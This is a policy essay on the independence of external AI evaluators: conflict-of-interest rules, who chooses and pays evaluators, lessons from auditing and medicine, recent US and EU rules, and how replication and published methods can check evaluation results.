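The rule about former employees is hard to apply to AI, because a model has no financial year. If the company designed and trained the new model after Emil left, he would not be checking his own work unless the model still depended on safeguards he had helped to write. A rule for AI evaluators should therefore cover the systems a person worked on as well as the date they left.

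The comparison is least certain for free computing. The SEC bars auditors from direct business relationships with their clients, except for providing professional services and making ordinary purchases as a customer. Free computing on a large scale does not look like an ordinary purchase, so it might well breach this rule or fail the general test.

| Emil's tie | Under AEF-1 | Under the SEC and PCAOB rules |
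|---|---|---|
| Left the company eight months ago | No simultaneous employment to report. The general duty to disclose may still apply. | He cannot audit any period in which he worked there. |
| $300,000 in shares | Disclose | Sell before joining the team |
| Free computing | Disclose if relevant | Probably a breach unless the firm pays for it as an ordinary customer would |
| Pending job offer | No specific question. The general duty should cover it. | Report the offer and leave the team |

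The SEC's rules are far stricter than METR's about Emil, but looser about payment. The SEC would let the company pay Emil's employer for the whole evaluation, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. METR does not accept such payment. An evaluator could therefore satisfy every rule for auditors and still depend on the company for most of its income.

### The gaps that Bak-Coleman found

After Bak-Coleman's first post on the Forum, people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1. In a second post on 3 December, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued that the standard had serious gaps in five areas: employment, control by competitors, personal relationships, future access and donors. He also complained that it ignored decades of research on conflicts of interest, and noted that the medical journal editors' policy takes about a page.

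Bak-Coleman's strongest point is about employment. The checklist asks only about simultaneous employment, so someone who resigned last week, a recent consultant and a person with a job offer can all answer no. He contrasts this with the scientific journal PNAS, which treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. The wording of section 2.4(5) supports him. Section 2.4 as a whole is broader and would cover a job offer, which is plainly a potential conflict of interest. An evaluator that reads the section carefully would disclose the offer, but one that only answers the checklist might not.

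Bak-Coleman gives examples from published work. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on persuasion by AI, is listed as a contributor on the GPT-4o system card, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. According to Bak-Coleman, the report's AEF-1 checklist does not show that Cunningham had recently worked at OpenAI.

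The third example is METR's November assessment of Anthropic. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was no. Bak-Coleman links to the disclosures section of METR's own assessment for this, so METR seems to have told its readers about the talks. The example shows how little disclosure requires, since an auditor who was discussing a job with a client would have had to leave the team. The assessment also came out shortly before Anthropic's planned share sale. None of the three examples is evidence that anyone changed a finding.

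Section 2.2 also leaves a gap on competitors, because it forbids control only by the company under test. OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic without breaching the rule. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded evaluators, because Anthropic invested in it in April 2025. If Anthropic still has the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under section 2.4(3) but could still do the evaluation. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the announcements do not state whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The Forum's letter would bar a competitor from owning or governing an embedded evaluator, though it is unclear whether a small investment counts as ownership.

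He also mentions a compromise that the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology use when they write medical guidelines. They treat a tie to a competing manufacturer as relevant, and a panel member with such a tie can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations it affects. An evaluator could similarly let someone with a tie and useful knowledge explain how a system works, but have colleagues draw the conclusions.

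His complaint about families is weaker if financial auditing is the standard for comparison. He imagines a founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company and starts an organisation to evaluate it. He argues that no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal this. The SEC's ban on shares would usually miss it too, because it covers spouses and dependants, and a sister's holding matters only if she owns more than five per cent of the company or controls it. The SEC could still apply its general test if the gift looked like a way around the rules. AI evaluators could adopt that test more easily than they could write a rule for every relative and friend.

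Bak-Coleman's two remaining objections are that AEF-1 cannot deal with a company's power to withhold future access, and that the Forum's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The general duty to disclose might cover donors' stakes, but an evaluator would first have to find out what its donors own. It could ask its largest donors to declare any such stakes as a condition of the gift. Some might refuse, and the evaluator would have to decide whether it could manage without their money.

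The Forum had already acknowledged in its September letter that its list was "not comprehensive" and that conditions of this kind should be "standardized, codified, and enforced". The easiest corrections would add little text. AEF-1 could include questions about work for AI companies over the past four years and about current job negotiations, and could extend section 2.2 to competitors.

### What stricter limits would cost

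Some advocates of formal AI auditing want to borrow more from accountancy. They would have evaluators keep a register of conflicts, bar audit leaders from directly owning shares in the company being audited, and limit what else an evaluator can sell to it. Charnock and colleagues focus more on how people move and how long they stay. They discuss rotating evaluators, setting cooling-off periods and keeping disclosure proportionate.

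| Measure | Threat it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Register of conflicts | Ties that readers or colleagues do not know about | Staff lose some privacy, and someone has to keep it current |
| No direct shares for lead evaluators | Personal profit from a favourable report | Former employees may be unable to sell shares in a private company, or may have to sell at a bad time |
| Limits on other services | Fear of losing a larger contract, and checking one's own work | The evaluator loses income and the company loses a well-informed adviser |
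| Rotation | Loyalty that grows while people work together | A new evaluator has to learn a complicated system |
| Cooling-off period | Hope of a job at the company | Evaluators become harder to recruit |
| Proportionate disclosure | Long lists in which readers overlook the important tie | Someone has to decide which ties are minor |

These measures mostly complement each other, because a ban on shares addresses financial ties and rotation addresses friendships. A small evaluator could start with the ban, since rotation is more expensive. A five-year rotation limit like the one for audit partners would have no effect on an embedding that lasts four months. An evaluator that repeatedly sends the same person to the same company would need a shorter limit, perhaps one that counts assignments.

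Which employers a cooling-off period should cover depends on its purpose. Charnock and colleagues want to protect trade secrets, so their rule mainly has to keep evaluators from taking one company's secrets to a rival. A rule meant to keep evaluators from favoring a future employer has to cover the company being tested. The study of credit analysts supports this second version.

Evaluators would dislike a rule that barred them for a year from joining any company they had tested. They would give up a very well-paid option, and some good candidates would refuse the job. Evaluation organizations might have to pay more or shorten the period for junior staff. They could also follow the auditors and apply the full period only to senior jobs, where the company has the most to offer.

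### Whether disclosure corrects for bias

AEF-1 asks for disclosure more often than for anything else, which makes sense only if disclosure helps. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested whether people who learn of an adviser's conflict can allow for it. Students guessed the value of the coins in six jars that they saw briefly from a distance, with advice from other students who could look at the jars closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. The researchers told only some of the students with conflicted advisers about the conflict.

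Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those with a hidden conflict suggested about $20, and those whose conflict was disclosed suggested about $24. Students who knew of the conflict discounted the advice, but too little to offset the extra exaggeration. They made larger errors and earned less than students who had not been told.

The paper offers two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, and they may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same three researchers found a similar pattern in experiments on house prices. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to comply, because refusing might look like an accusation. The pressure eased when people could decide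 in private. This pressure probably matters little to someone reading an evaluation at home, but it might affect an official who deals with the evaluator every month.

Unlike a student who advises a stranger about a jar of coins, an AI evaluator puts its name on a report that other specialists read, and it wants people to believe its next report too. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang examined one of these differences in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (2009). They found that disclosure reduced bias when the people receiving advice could pay to punish their adviser. In *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (2013), Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters found that disclosure made no difference either way. Disclosure therefore doesn't always have the harmful effect seen in the coin experiment, but these results also give little reason to think that disclosure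 alone makes advice more honest.

Disclosure can work better when advisers are able to give up the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept an incentive that conflicted with their clients' interests. More advisers declined it when they would have to disclose it, and their clients got better advice. An AI evaluator can likewise sell shares or end job talks, so a disclosure rule may reduce conflicts before anyone reads a disclosure. But it cannot do much about ties such as a marriage or a past job.

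Studies of expert readers also give mixed results. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues showed 269 doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and funder. Doctors' odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a drug company had funded the trial as when the National Institutes of Health had. The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones, but they marked down company-funded trials whatever their quality. If people read AI evaluations this way, a careful evaluator with a disclosed tie would lose credibility along with a careless one.

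Leslie John and colleagues found no such effect in *Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review* (2019). An emergency medicine journal randomly decided whether its reviewers would see the authors' disclosures. The disclosures made no detectable difference to reviewers' scores across 1,480 manuscripts. Unlike the doctors in the earlier study, these reviewers judged real papers in full, and they may have thought they could assess the work without considering who had paid for it.

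Readers in the two studies seem to have made opposite mistakes, and neither group had a reliable way to judge how much a tie should matter. No one can tell how biased Emil's report is from a statement that he owns $300,000 in shares. Disclosure is more useful to someone who can act on it, such as a colleague who can take Emil off the evaluation or a regulator who can refuse to rely on his report.

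### The European Union's requirements

The European Commission's AI Office may become that kind of reader. The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show compliance by following the GPAI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025. Companies that follow it commit to having adequately qualified, independent external evaluators test such a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched early enough and found nobody suitable. The second exception is useful because evaluators are scarce, but it could also weaken the requirement, since a stricter test of independence makes it easier for a company to report that nobody passed.

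The AI Office is still defining "qualified" and "independent". At a workshop on 15 July 2026, it presented a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organisations, who suggested clarifications, including on how to score financial and managerial independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published with the workshop report in October, describes evaluators who have the right expertise and are free from the company's "managerial, financial or operational influence". The office says its views may still change.

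Unlike the all-or-nothing rules for auditors, a score would let the AI Office give some credit to an evaluator with excellent testers and a minor tie, and less to one with no ties but little experience. But if expertise can make up for dependence in a single score, an evaluator that gets most of its income from the company might still receive a respectable total. Separate scores for qualifications and independence, with a minimum for each, would prevent this.

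The emphasis on the company's influence also does not address some of the critics' worries. Emil's shares and job offer would fit under financial influence, and his free computing could count as financial or operational. A donor with a stake in the company is harder to classify, and a strong prior belief that AI is dangerous does not fit at all. The office also has a tie to one prominent evaluator, METR, which earns a small part of its income from a contract to help the office assess the risk of losing control of AI. The contract is no reason to suspect METR of favouring an AI company, but someone other than the office's METR contacts should do the scoring. Under the Code, the company still appoints the evaluator, whatever score the evaluator receives.

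## The view that a company must neither choose nor pay its evaluator

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate Anthropic's models from inside the company. Staff from Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will attack the models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work.

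Anthropic pays Accenture directly. It cited the "importance and urgency of this work" as its reason for not waiting for a settled system for funding independent evaluation. It said that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the company had already proposed this in a policy framework in June.

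Anthropic agrees that an AI company should not keep paying its own evaluator. Its stricter critics think the company should not choose the evaluator either. Changing who pays would not satisfy them, because Anthropic could still choose Accenture and have a fund pay the bill.

### Accenture's other business with AI companies

Accenture's business ties to Anthropic are probably a larger conflict of interest than the evaluation fee. In December 2025 the two firms formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, which helps other businesses use Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture already had the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also advertises a cybersecurity platform launched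 with Anthropic. A damaging report on Claude would therefore hurt products that Accenture sells.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that Accenture's joint business with Anthropic conflicts with the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with AI companies. Leaving the joint business would not be enough to meet that condition, because Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025).

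Accenture has some advantages as an evaluator. It uses Claude heavily, so it wants to know about the flaws, although it might prefer to hear of them privately. It is also large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, which a small nonprofit might not be. But Arthur Andersen could have survived without Enron, whose fees were well under one per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue. Those fees mattered far more to the Houston partners who ran the account and decided what to challenge.

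### How choosing and paying affect findings

A company that hires its own evaluator can get a more favorable report because the evaluator wants another contract and softens its findings. The report can also be more favorable without anyone being dishonest.

Suppose five honest evaluators would each examine the same safeguards. Because they differ in skill and in what they count as serious, they would report two, three, four, six and nine serious flaws. A company that knows their reputations can hire the one that would report two. Readers would then learn of two flaws, although the average across all five evaluators would be 4.8. The chosen evaluator owns no shares in the company, has no friends there and isn't thinking about a second contract, so a disclosure form would reveal nothing wrong.

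Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) cite credit rating agencies as a warning in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate the securities they were selling. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Many top-rated securities turned out to be backed by risky mortgages, and investors who had relied on the ratings lost heavily. The agencies had also badly underestimated how far American house prices could fall, so the crisis does not show how much of the error came from wanting to please the banks.

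Taking away a company's power to choose its evaluator seems more important than stopping it from paying. If a charity pays the evaluator but the company decides whom to admit, the evaluator still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. If somebody else chooses, being lenient no longer helps the evaluator get its next job, even when the company pays. For example, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, can order a review of a firm and appoint the outside "skilled person" who conducts it, while the firm pays the bill.

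A company sometimes has a reason to choose a strict evaluator, because a report from a notoriously lenient one is not convincing. Anthropic kept working with METR after METR found flaws in its monitoring system in March. Reuters reported that by October, six METR employees had office space and company hardware at Anthropic. This is only one case, and Anthropic was under heavy public scrutiny at the time. A company with a worse problem to hide might choose differently, and outsiders would not know which evaluators it had turned down.

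### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these incentives comes from a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The state required certain factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor.

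The researchers took 473 factories and randomly put about half of them under a new system. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- Each factory got an auditor at random and could not pick its own.
- The auditors' pay came from a central pool, at a fixed rate meant to cover proper testing.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of the factories soon after the audit and took the same measurements again. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
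- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

The remaining factories stayed under the old system, and the researchers had independent measurements taken there too. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of these factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the tiny particles in smoke, when the real figure was 59 per cent. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

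Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so it is unlikely that the new system had simply attracted more honest people.

Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, a modest drop relative to the usual differences between factories. Most of the drop came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of action by the regulator once it knew how much they polluted.

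The researchers introduced the measures together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment may have had most of the effect, or the back-checks may have made auditors report honestly regardless of who paid them. The Gujarat experiment therefore doesn't prove that pooled funding works by itself. Without back-checks, an auditor with a guaranteed fee would have little reason to climb the chimney and take the measurement, even with little reason to lie for the factory.

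The back-checks in this package would be hard to copy for AI. An engineer can measure the same smoke with the same instrument a few days later, but two good teams can each spend a week looking for ways past a model's safeguards and get different results without either being careless or dishonest. A back-check could catch an evaluator that had invented a test or left out a bad score, but it would be much worse at catching one that had called a serious flaw minor.

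The small number of AI evaluators is another difficulty. Gujarat had enough auditors who could do roughly the same job that little was lost by choosing among them at random. A random draw among AI evaluators might send biologists to test a model's hacking ability. A scheme could draw only from qualified evaluators, but for some tasks there might be only two, and the company would soon learn which it preferred.

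Gujarat's regulator also had the power to close factories. Accurate audits were useful because the regulator could act on them, but AI evaluators often report to nobody with similar power.

### Industry money in medical research

Medicine has far more data on who pays for research, though it is weaker evidence about cause. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) pooled 75 papers comparing drug and medical device studies by funder. It is a Cochrane review, so the team searched for all the relevant research and combined it using a method announced in advance.

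Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their conclusions also matched their results less often. The estimate for harmful side effects was too uncertain to show a difference.

The review's most interesting finding for AI evaluation is that the sponsored studies did at least as well as the others on the usual checks of quality. They were as good at assigning patients to treatments at random, for example, and somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that these checks miss a bias that comes with industry money.

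The ratio of 1.27 does not show how much of the difference in results comes from bias, because funders were not randomly assigned to drugs. A manufacturer may pay for trials mainly when it already expects the product to succeed, in which case its trials would have better results even if everyone involved were scrupulous. It may also compare its drug with a weak rival or with too low a dose of a good one, and unfavourable trials may never have reached a journal.

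The comparison with Accenture is also loose because drug companies often design and run the trials they sponsor, so many of those trials resemble an AI company's own tests more than an outside evaluation. But the trials' possible reliance on weak comparisons is still relevant, because an AI company could let an evaluator report everything it found and still get a good report by steering the evaluator towards questions on which the model does well.

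### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, want AI companies to pay into a common fund that would select and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At mid-2025 spending levels, they calculated, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, about what a large American company pays its financial auditor.

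An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would decide who qualifies as an evaluator, set out approved methods and move evaluators to a different company after a fixed period. Evaluators would have a protected way to report interference. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, a body founded by AI companies, could bring the first members together and provide the initial funding.

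Anthropic could presumably afford to contribute to a fund. Its expected investment with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, four times the top of Koivula and Tlaie's range, though that money is meant for building capacity and is not all fees.

The main objection is that the companies could stop funding the evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues make this point about the Oversight Board, an outside body that hears appeals against Meta's decisions to remove posts. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back money it has already given, but the board depends on Meta to add more as the money runs out. An AI company that disliked the evaluators' reports could likewise pay the rest of its current share and decline to promise another.

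A pooled fund also protects evaluators better from pressure by one company than from pressure by all of them. The other contributors can keep the fund going if OpenAI alone objects to a report, but the fund's managers may be reluctant to fund work on a risk that every AI company would rather evaluators didn't ask about. Starting the fund through an industry body makes this problem worse, although someone has to provide the initial money.

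Public money could help. The US Environmental Protection Agency and car makers both fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. One committee oversees the institute's research, a separate one reviews it, and neither funder judges the science. The car makers could shrink the institute by refusing to pay, but they could not close it. This model would suit AI evaluation fairly well if a government were willing to contribute.

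### Donors and governments

Philanthropy already pays for some of the best-known evaluations. METR refuses company money, so the hope of a fee does not influence its decisions. Anthropic has said that nonprofits such as METR could try embedded evaluation with their own funds. But Koivula and Tlaie think philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. A foundation can change its priorities in a year when AI companies are releasing more models than ever. Some donors also own shares in those companies.

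Donations also leave the company in control of access to its models. METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement and disclosed that Anthropic had been able to review and edit the summary, Tom's Guide reported. METR approved the final text, which is some protection, but no donor could have given METR the right to test the model without Anthropic's consent. Experts have also raised the concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, Reuters reported, and donations do not address that concern.

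A government institute does not need the company's money, and a government can pass a law requiring companies to give the institute access. Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. A government institute may be the only realistic option for tests that involve secret information about weapons. Without legal powers, though, it still depends on the company's cooperation. The UK institute, for example, could not properly test OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5.

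The other worry is political pressure. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June that year the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, also removed "safety" from the American institute's name and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Both decisions show how easily politicians can change which risks an institute examines, though neither changed a test result. As in the drug studies, the choice of what to test can matter as much as the results.

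Governments also have their own interests in AI companies. In 2025 the British government signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to explore the use of AI in public services. A finding that a partner's model is unsafe would be unwelcome to a minister who had just announced such an agreement. However, a minister usually has to redirect a public institute openly, which lets opponents object, whereas a company can pass over a strict evaluator without anyone else finding out.

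Kalkar and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to shield any body that oversees evaluators from political shifts, funding restrictions and government salary caps. Salary caps are easy to overlook, but an institute free of political interference can still fail if its best testers leave for AI companies that pay several times as much.

### Licensed verification organisations

Several American states are trying an arrangement partway between private and public evaluation. A regulator licenses private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check whether AI systems meet set requirements. The regulator decides which bodies are competent and independent enough, and can later withdraw their licences.

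Licensing alone does not change who chooses or pays the evaluator. The credit rating agencies had official status before 2008, and banks could still shop among them for favourable ratings. A licence might even make a lenient evaluator more useful to a company, because the evaluator's reports would carry the state's authority. Connecticut's pilot programme will approve up to five IVOs, and companies can use verification by one of them as supporting evidence in a civil case. This gives companies good reason to seek verification, and to seek it from the most lenient IVO.

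Kalkar and colleagues therefore want to combine licences with compulsory fees. An oversight body, which need not be part of the government, would license the IVOs, and a separately governed fund administrator would collect the fees and assign the work. IVOs would bid by submitting an evaluation plan, and a committee would compare prices only among technically adequate plans. A company could object to an IVO that had a documented conflict or lacked the right skills, but could not pick a replacement. The administrator would pay the IVO as it completed each stage, with no bonus for a good result or for a long list of failures.

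The proposal comes closer to the Gujarat package than Koivula and Tlaie's does:

| Gujarat | Koivula and Tlaie | Kalkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | A fund selects evaluators and rotates them | A committee assigns IVOs by rotation or competition |
| Fixed pay from a central pool | Pay from a pool that companies join voluntarily | Pay from a compulsory pool |
| Engineers repeat a random sample of measurements | No repeat tests specified | The licensing body reviews a random sample of evaluations, and a reserve pays for repeating some |
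| A bonus for accuracy | None | Better work improves an IVO's chance of future assignments |

All four people behind the second proposal are affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and evaluators as a group would gain from a law that made companies pay for evaluation. This is a reason to want someone else's estimate of what the scheme would cost, but not to reject the design, which would also take away evaluators' freedom to seek clients.

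Cost is one of the practical objections. The scheme needs a licensing body, a fund administrator, organisations that certify individual evaluators, others that validate their methods, and an authority to settle disputes. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of these do not exist or have no mandate for the work. If only a few large firms could afford to meet the requirements, the licence might protect them from competition. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, raised a similar concern when he warned that a handful of entities should not control oversight, as The Straits Times reported.

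Having a committee appoint the evaluator could also be too slow. AI companies release a new model about every two months, according to a figure that Kalkar and colleagues cite. A committee that waits for a model, invites bids and compares plans might appoint the evaluator after the company has moved on to its next model. To avoid this, the committee would have to assign evaluators ahead of time, perhaps for a year, and let them start as soon as a model was ready. Each evaluator would then have a longer relationship with one company, but the company would not have chosen the evaluator.

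Changing who pays evaluators would not widen the small social circle most of them come from, either. Even if a fund assigned METR to Anthropic without asking Anthropic, the two would still share former colleagues.

### What the Illinois and California laws leave to the company

In 2026 Illinois enacted one law on outside evaluation and California enacted two. As Kalkar and colleagues describe them, they settle some questions and leave others open:

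| Law | What the state requires | What the company can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | From 2028, large frontier AI companies need an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year | Which qualified auditor to hire |
| California SB 813 | An organisation that wants to act as an IVO must earn a state designation by 2028 | Whether to have an evaluation at all, and which IVO to use |
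| California AB 1405 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 | Whether to hire one, and which |

Illinois goes furthest, because it requires large AI companies to undergo an outside audit. A company can still shop for a lenient auditor, however, because the law requires auditors to be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier AI companies but names no authority to approve them. The requirement of financial independence should rule out an auditor that owns shares in the company, and it might well rule out Accenture because of its joint business. It can hardly rule out the audit fee if companies are to hire the auditors themselves. An auditor that earned most of its income from annual audits of one company would be a harder case, and the company's own lawyers would probably be the first to decide it.

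California has gone further in setting out who qualifies. Under SB 813 the state's Government Operations Agency will designate IVOs that show "expertise, independence, and documented methods". This should keep out the worst evaluators. It does not help with the five honest evaluators who differ in strictness, since all five could earn the designation and the company could still hire the most lenient one, or none of them. The register under AB 1405 will make it easier for a journalist or a regulator to see who is working as an evaluator.

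The two states' approaches would work better together. A company would have to get an audit, as in Illinois, from an organisation that the state had examined, as in California. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill that Congress has not passed, would do roughly this for the largest AI companies by requiring an assessment every six months from IVOs licensed by the Department of Commerce. A rival federal proposal, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would also license IVOs but would protect them from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, which would remove one of the few deterrents to lenient evaluation.

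None of these measures takes the choice of evaluator away from the company the way Gujarat did. Illinois could do so without first building a fund. The state could keep a list of qualified auditors and draw one for each company every year, and the company could keep paying the fee. The state would need some way to match auditors to each company's risks, and it should occasionally send a second team to repeat part of the work. This would cost the companies little more than the audits they already have to buy.

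## The view that replicable methods answer doubts about the evaluator

People who take this view would rather check an evaluator's results than its ties. Suppose Farah, who left an AI company last year, reports that the company's newest model completed 40 of 100 hacking tasks. A reader who distrusts her can look into her shares and friendships or ask a rival evaluator to run the same tasks. If the rival counts 41 successes, Farah's old job probably did not distort her count. A count of 60 would mean something is wrong with at least one of the evaluations, whatever her ties are.

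Repeating the work also catches honest mistakes, which rules about evaluators' ties don't prevent. No rule can forbid evaluators from having convictions about the danger, but repeating the work can help with those too if evaluators who disagree run the same tasks.

Government evaluators broadly support this view. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that an international network of their institutes, with ten members including Britain, the United States and the European Union, agreed that evaluations should be "transparent and, in principle, repeatable". The members did not agree on how much evaluators should share. They also do not treat replication as a substitute for disclosure. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), also asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the company, partly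 so that readers can judge whether someone else should repeat the test.

### What a repeat can and cannot expose

The simplest repeat uses the same tasks, model and settings. It would show whether Farah had invented results, miscounted them or left out bad runs. But if she had picked unusually easy tasks, her rival would get the same misleading score.

To catch that, the rival has to write new tasks that test the same claim about hacking. New tasks can also expose errors in the original answer key, or reveal that a model had seen the old questions in training. But a different score is harder to interpret, because the new tasks may be more difficult.

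Neither repeat helps if Farah tested the wrong thing. Her tasks might last an hour each, while the real worry is an attacker who leaves the model running for a month. Finding this out requires reasoning about what could go wrong in the world, and people who know the subject can help with that even if they have never run an evaluation.

| Check | Faults it can expose | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
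| Rerun the same tasks | Invented or miscounted results, missing runs, undisclosed settings | A slanted choice of tasks, errors in the marking key |
| Test the same claim with new tasks | A slanted choice of tasks, leaked answers, errors in the marking key | A claim that has little to do with the real risk |
| Ask whether the claim was the right one | A convenient or irrelevant question | Errors in the score |

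### What an evaluator has to publish

Another evaluator can't repeat a test from a headline score. ISED's guidance and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, which covers automated tests, ask for much the same information:

- The exact version of the model and the provider that hosted it. Two providers can serve the same model with different capabilities, for example because one has compressed it to save computing.
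- The settings, including how much reasoning the model could do and whether its safeguards were on.
- The full prompts, including any standing instructions.
- The tools the model could use, and the software that carried out its commands and kept track of its progress.
- The scoring method. If a second model graded the answers, evaluators should give its version and instructions and say how often humans checked it.
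- Any runs that failed or that the evaluator left out, with the reasons.
- The uncertainty in the score.

The network also tells evaluators to keep complete logs and record which version of the code produced them.

Small details of a test can greatly change its result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI hacking test in which raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59 per cent. An evaluator who wanted a reassuring score could choose the smaller budget and still report every success honestly.

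Readers also need to know about failed runs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that xAI's Grok 4 scored 2 per cent on its hardest mathematics problems, or one problem out of 48. Connection errors affected eight others, which Epoch AI's procedure generally marked as wrong. Had Grok 4 solved all eight, it would have scored 19 per cent. That is very unlikely for a model that solved only one of the other 40, but readers can calculate this upper limit only because Epoch AI reported the errors.

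An evaluator can also make a model look better, or more dangerous, by trying many prompts and reporting the one that worked best. To prevent this, the network recommends looking at a handful of tasks first, adjusting the prompts on another 70 to 80 per cent, and keeping the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. It calls adjusting and scoring on the same tasks one of the most common and most serious mistakes in this kind of work.

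### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

FrontierMath is the best-known case in which a company's tie to a test cast doubt on a score. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024. Its problems were new and unpublished, so models should not have seen them in training, and the best models solved fewer than 2 per cent. On 20 December OpenAI presented its o3 model and claimed a score of about 25 per cent. Epoch AI did not publicly acknowledge OpenAI's support for the benchmark until then, and it still did not say that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the answers.

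In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch AI complained on the forum LessWrong that mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's role, as Meyer reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (2025). The complaint was about more than the score, because a company can use hard problems to improve a model as well as to measure it. A mathematician who wanted to help the public follow AI progress might not have wanted to help OpenAI improve its models. Meyer's title quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, on how OpenAI had presented o3.

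Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then described the arrangement. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and had the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 whose solutions it would not receive. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

Epoch AI also needed permission to name OpenAI as its funder. It asked before the November announcement and received permission only ahead of the o3 launch, so OpenAI was partly responsible for the secrecy towards the public. But the contract had never stopped Epoch AI from telling its contributors that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI admitted that many of them had not known.

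The 50 held-out problems were supposed to be the safeguard. An evaluator keeps such questions from the company so that its model cannot score highly by having seen them before. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, at first wrote as though the set already existed, but Epoch AI said in a fuller account that it was still finalising the problems. The set was also only partly held out, because OpenAI would receive the questions, though not the solutions.

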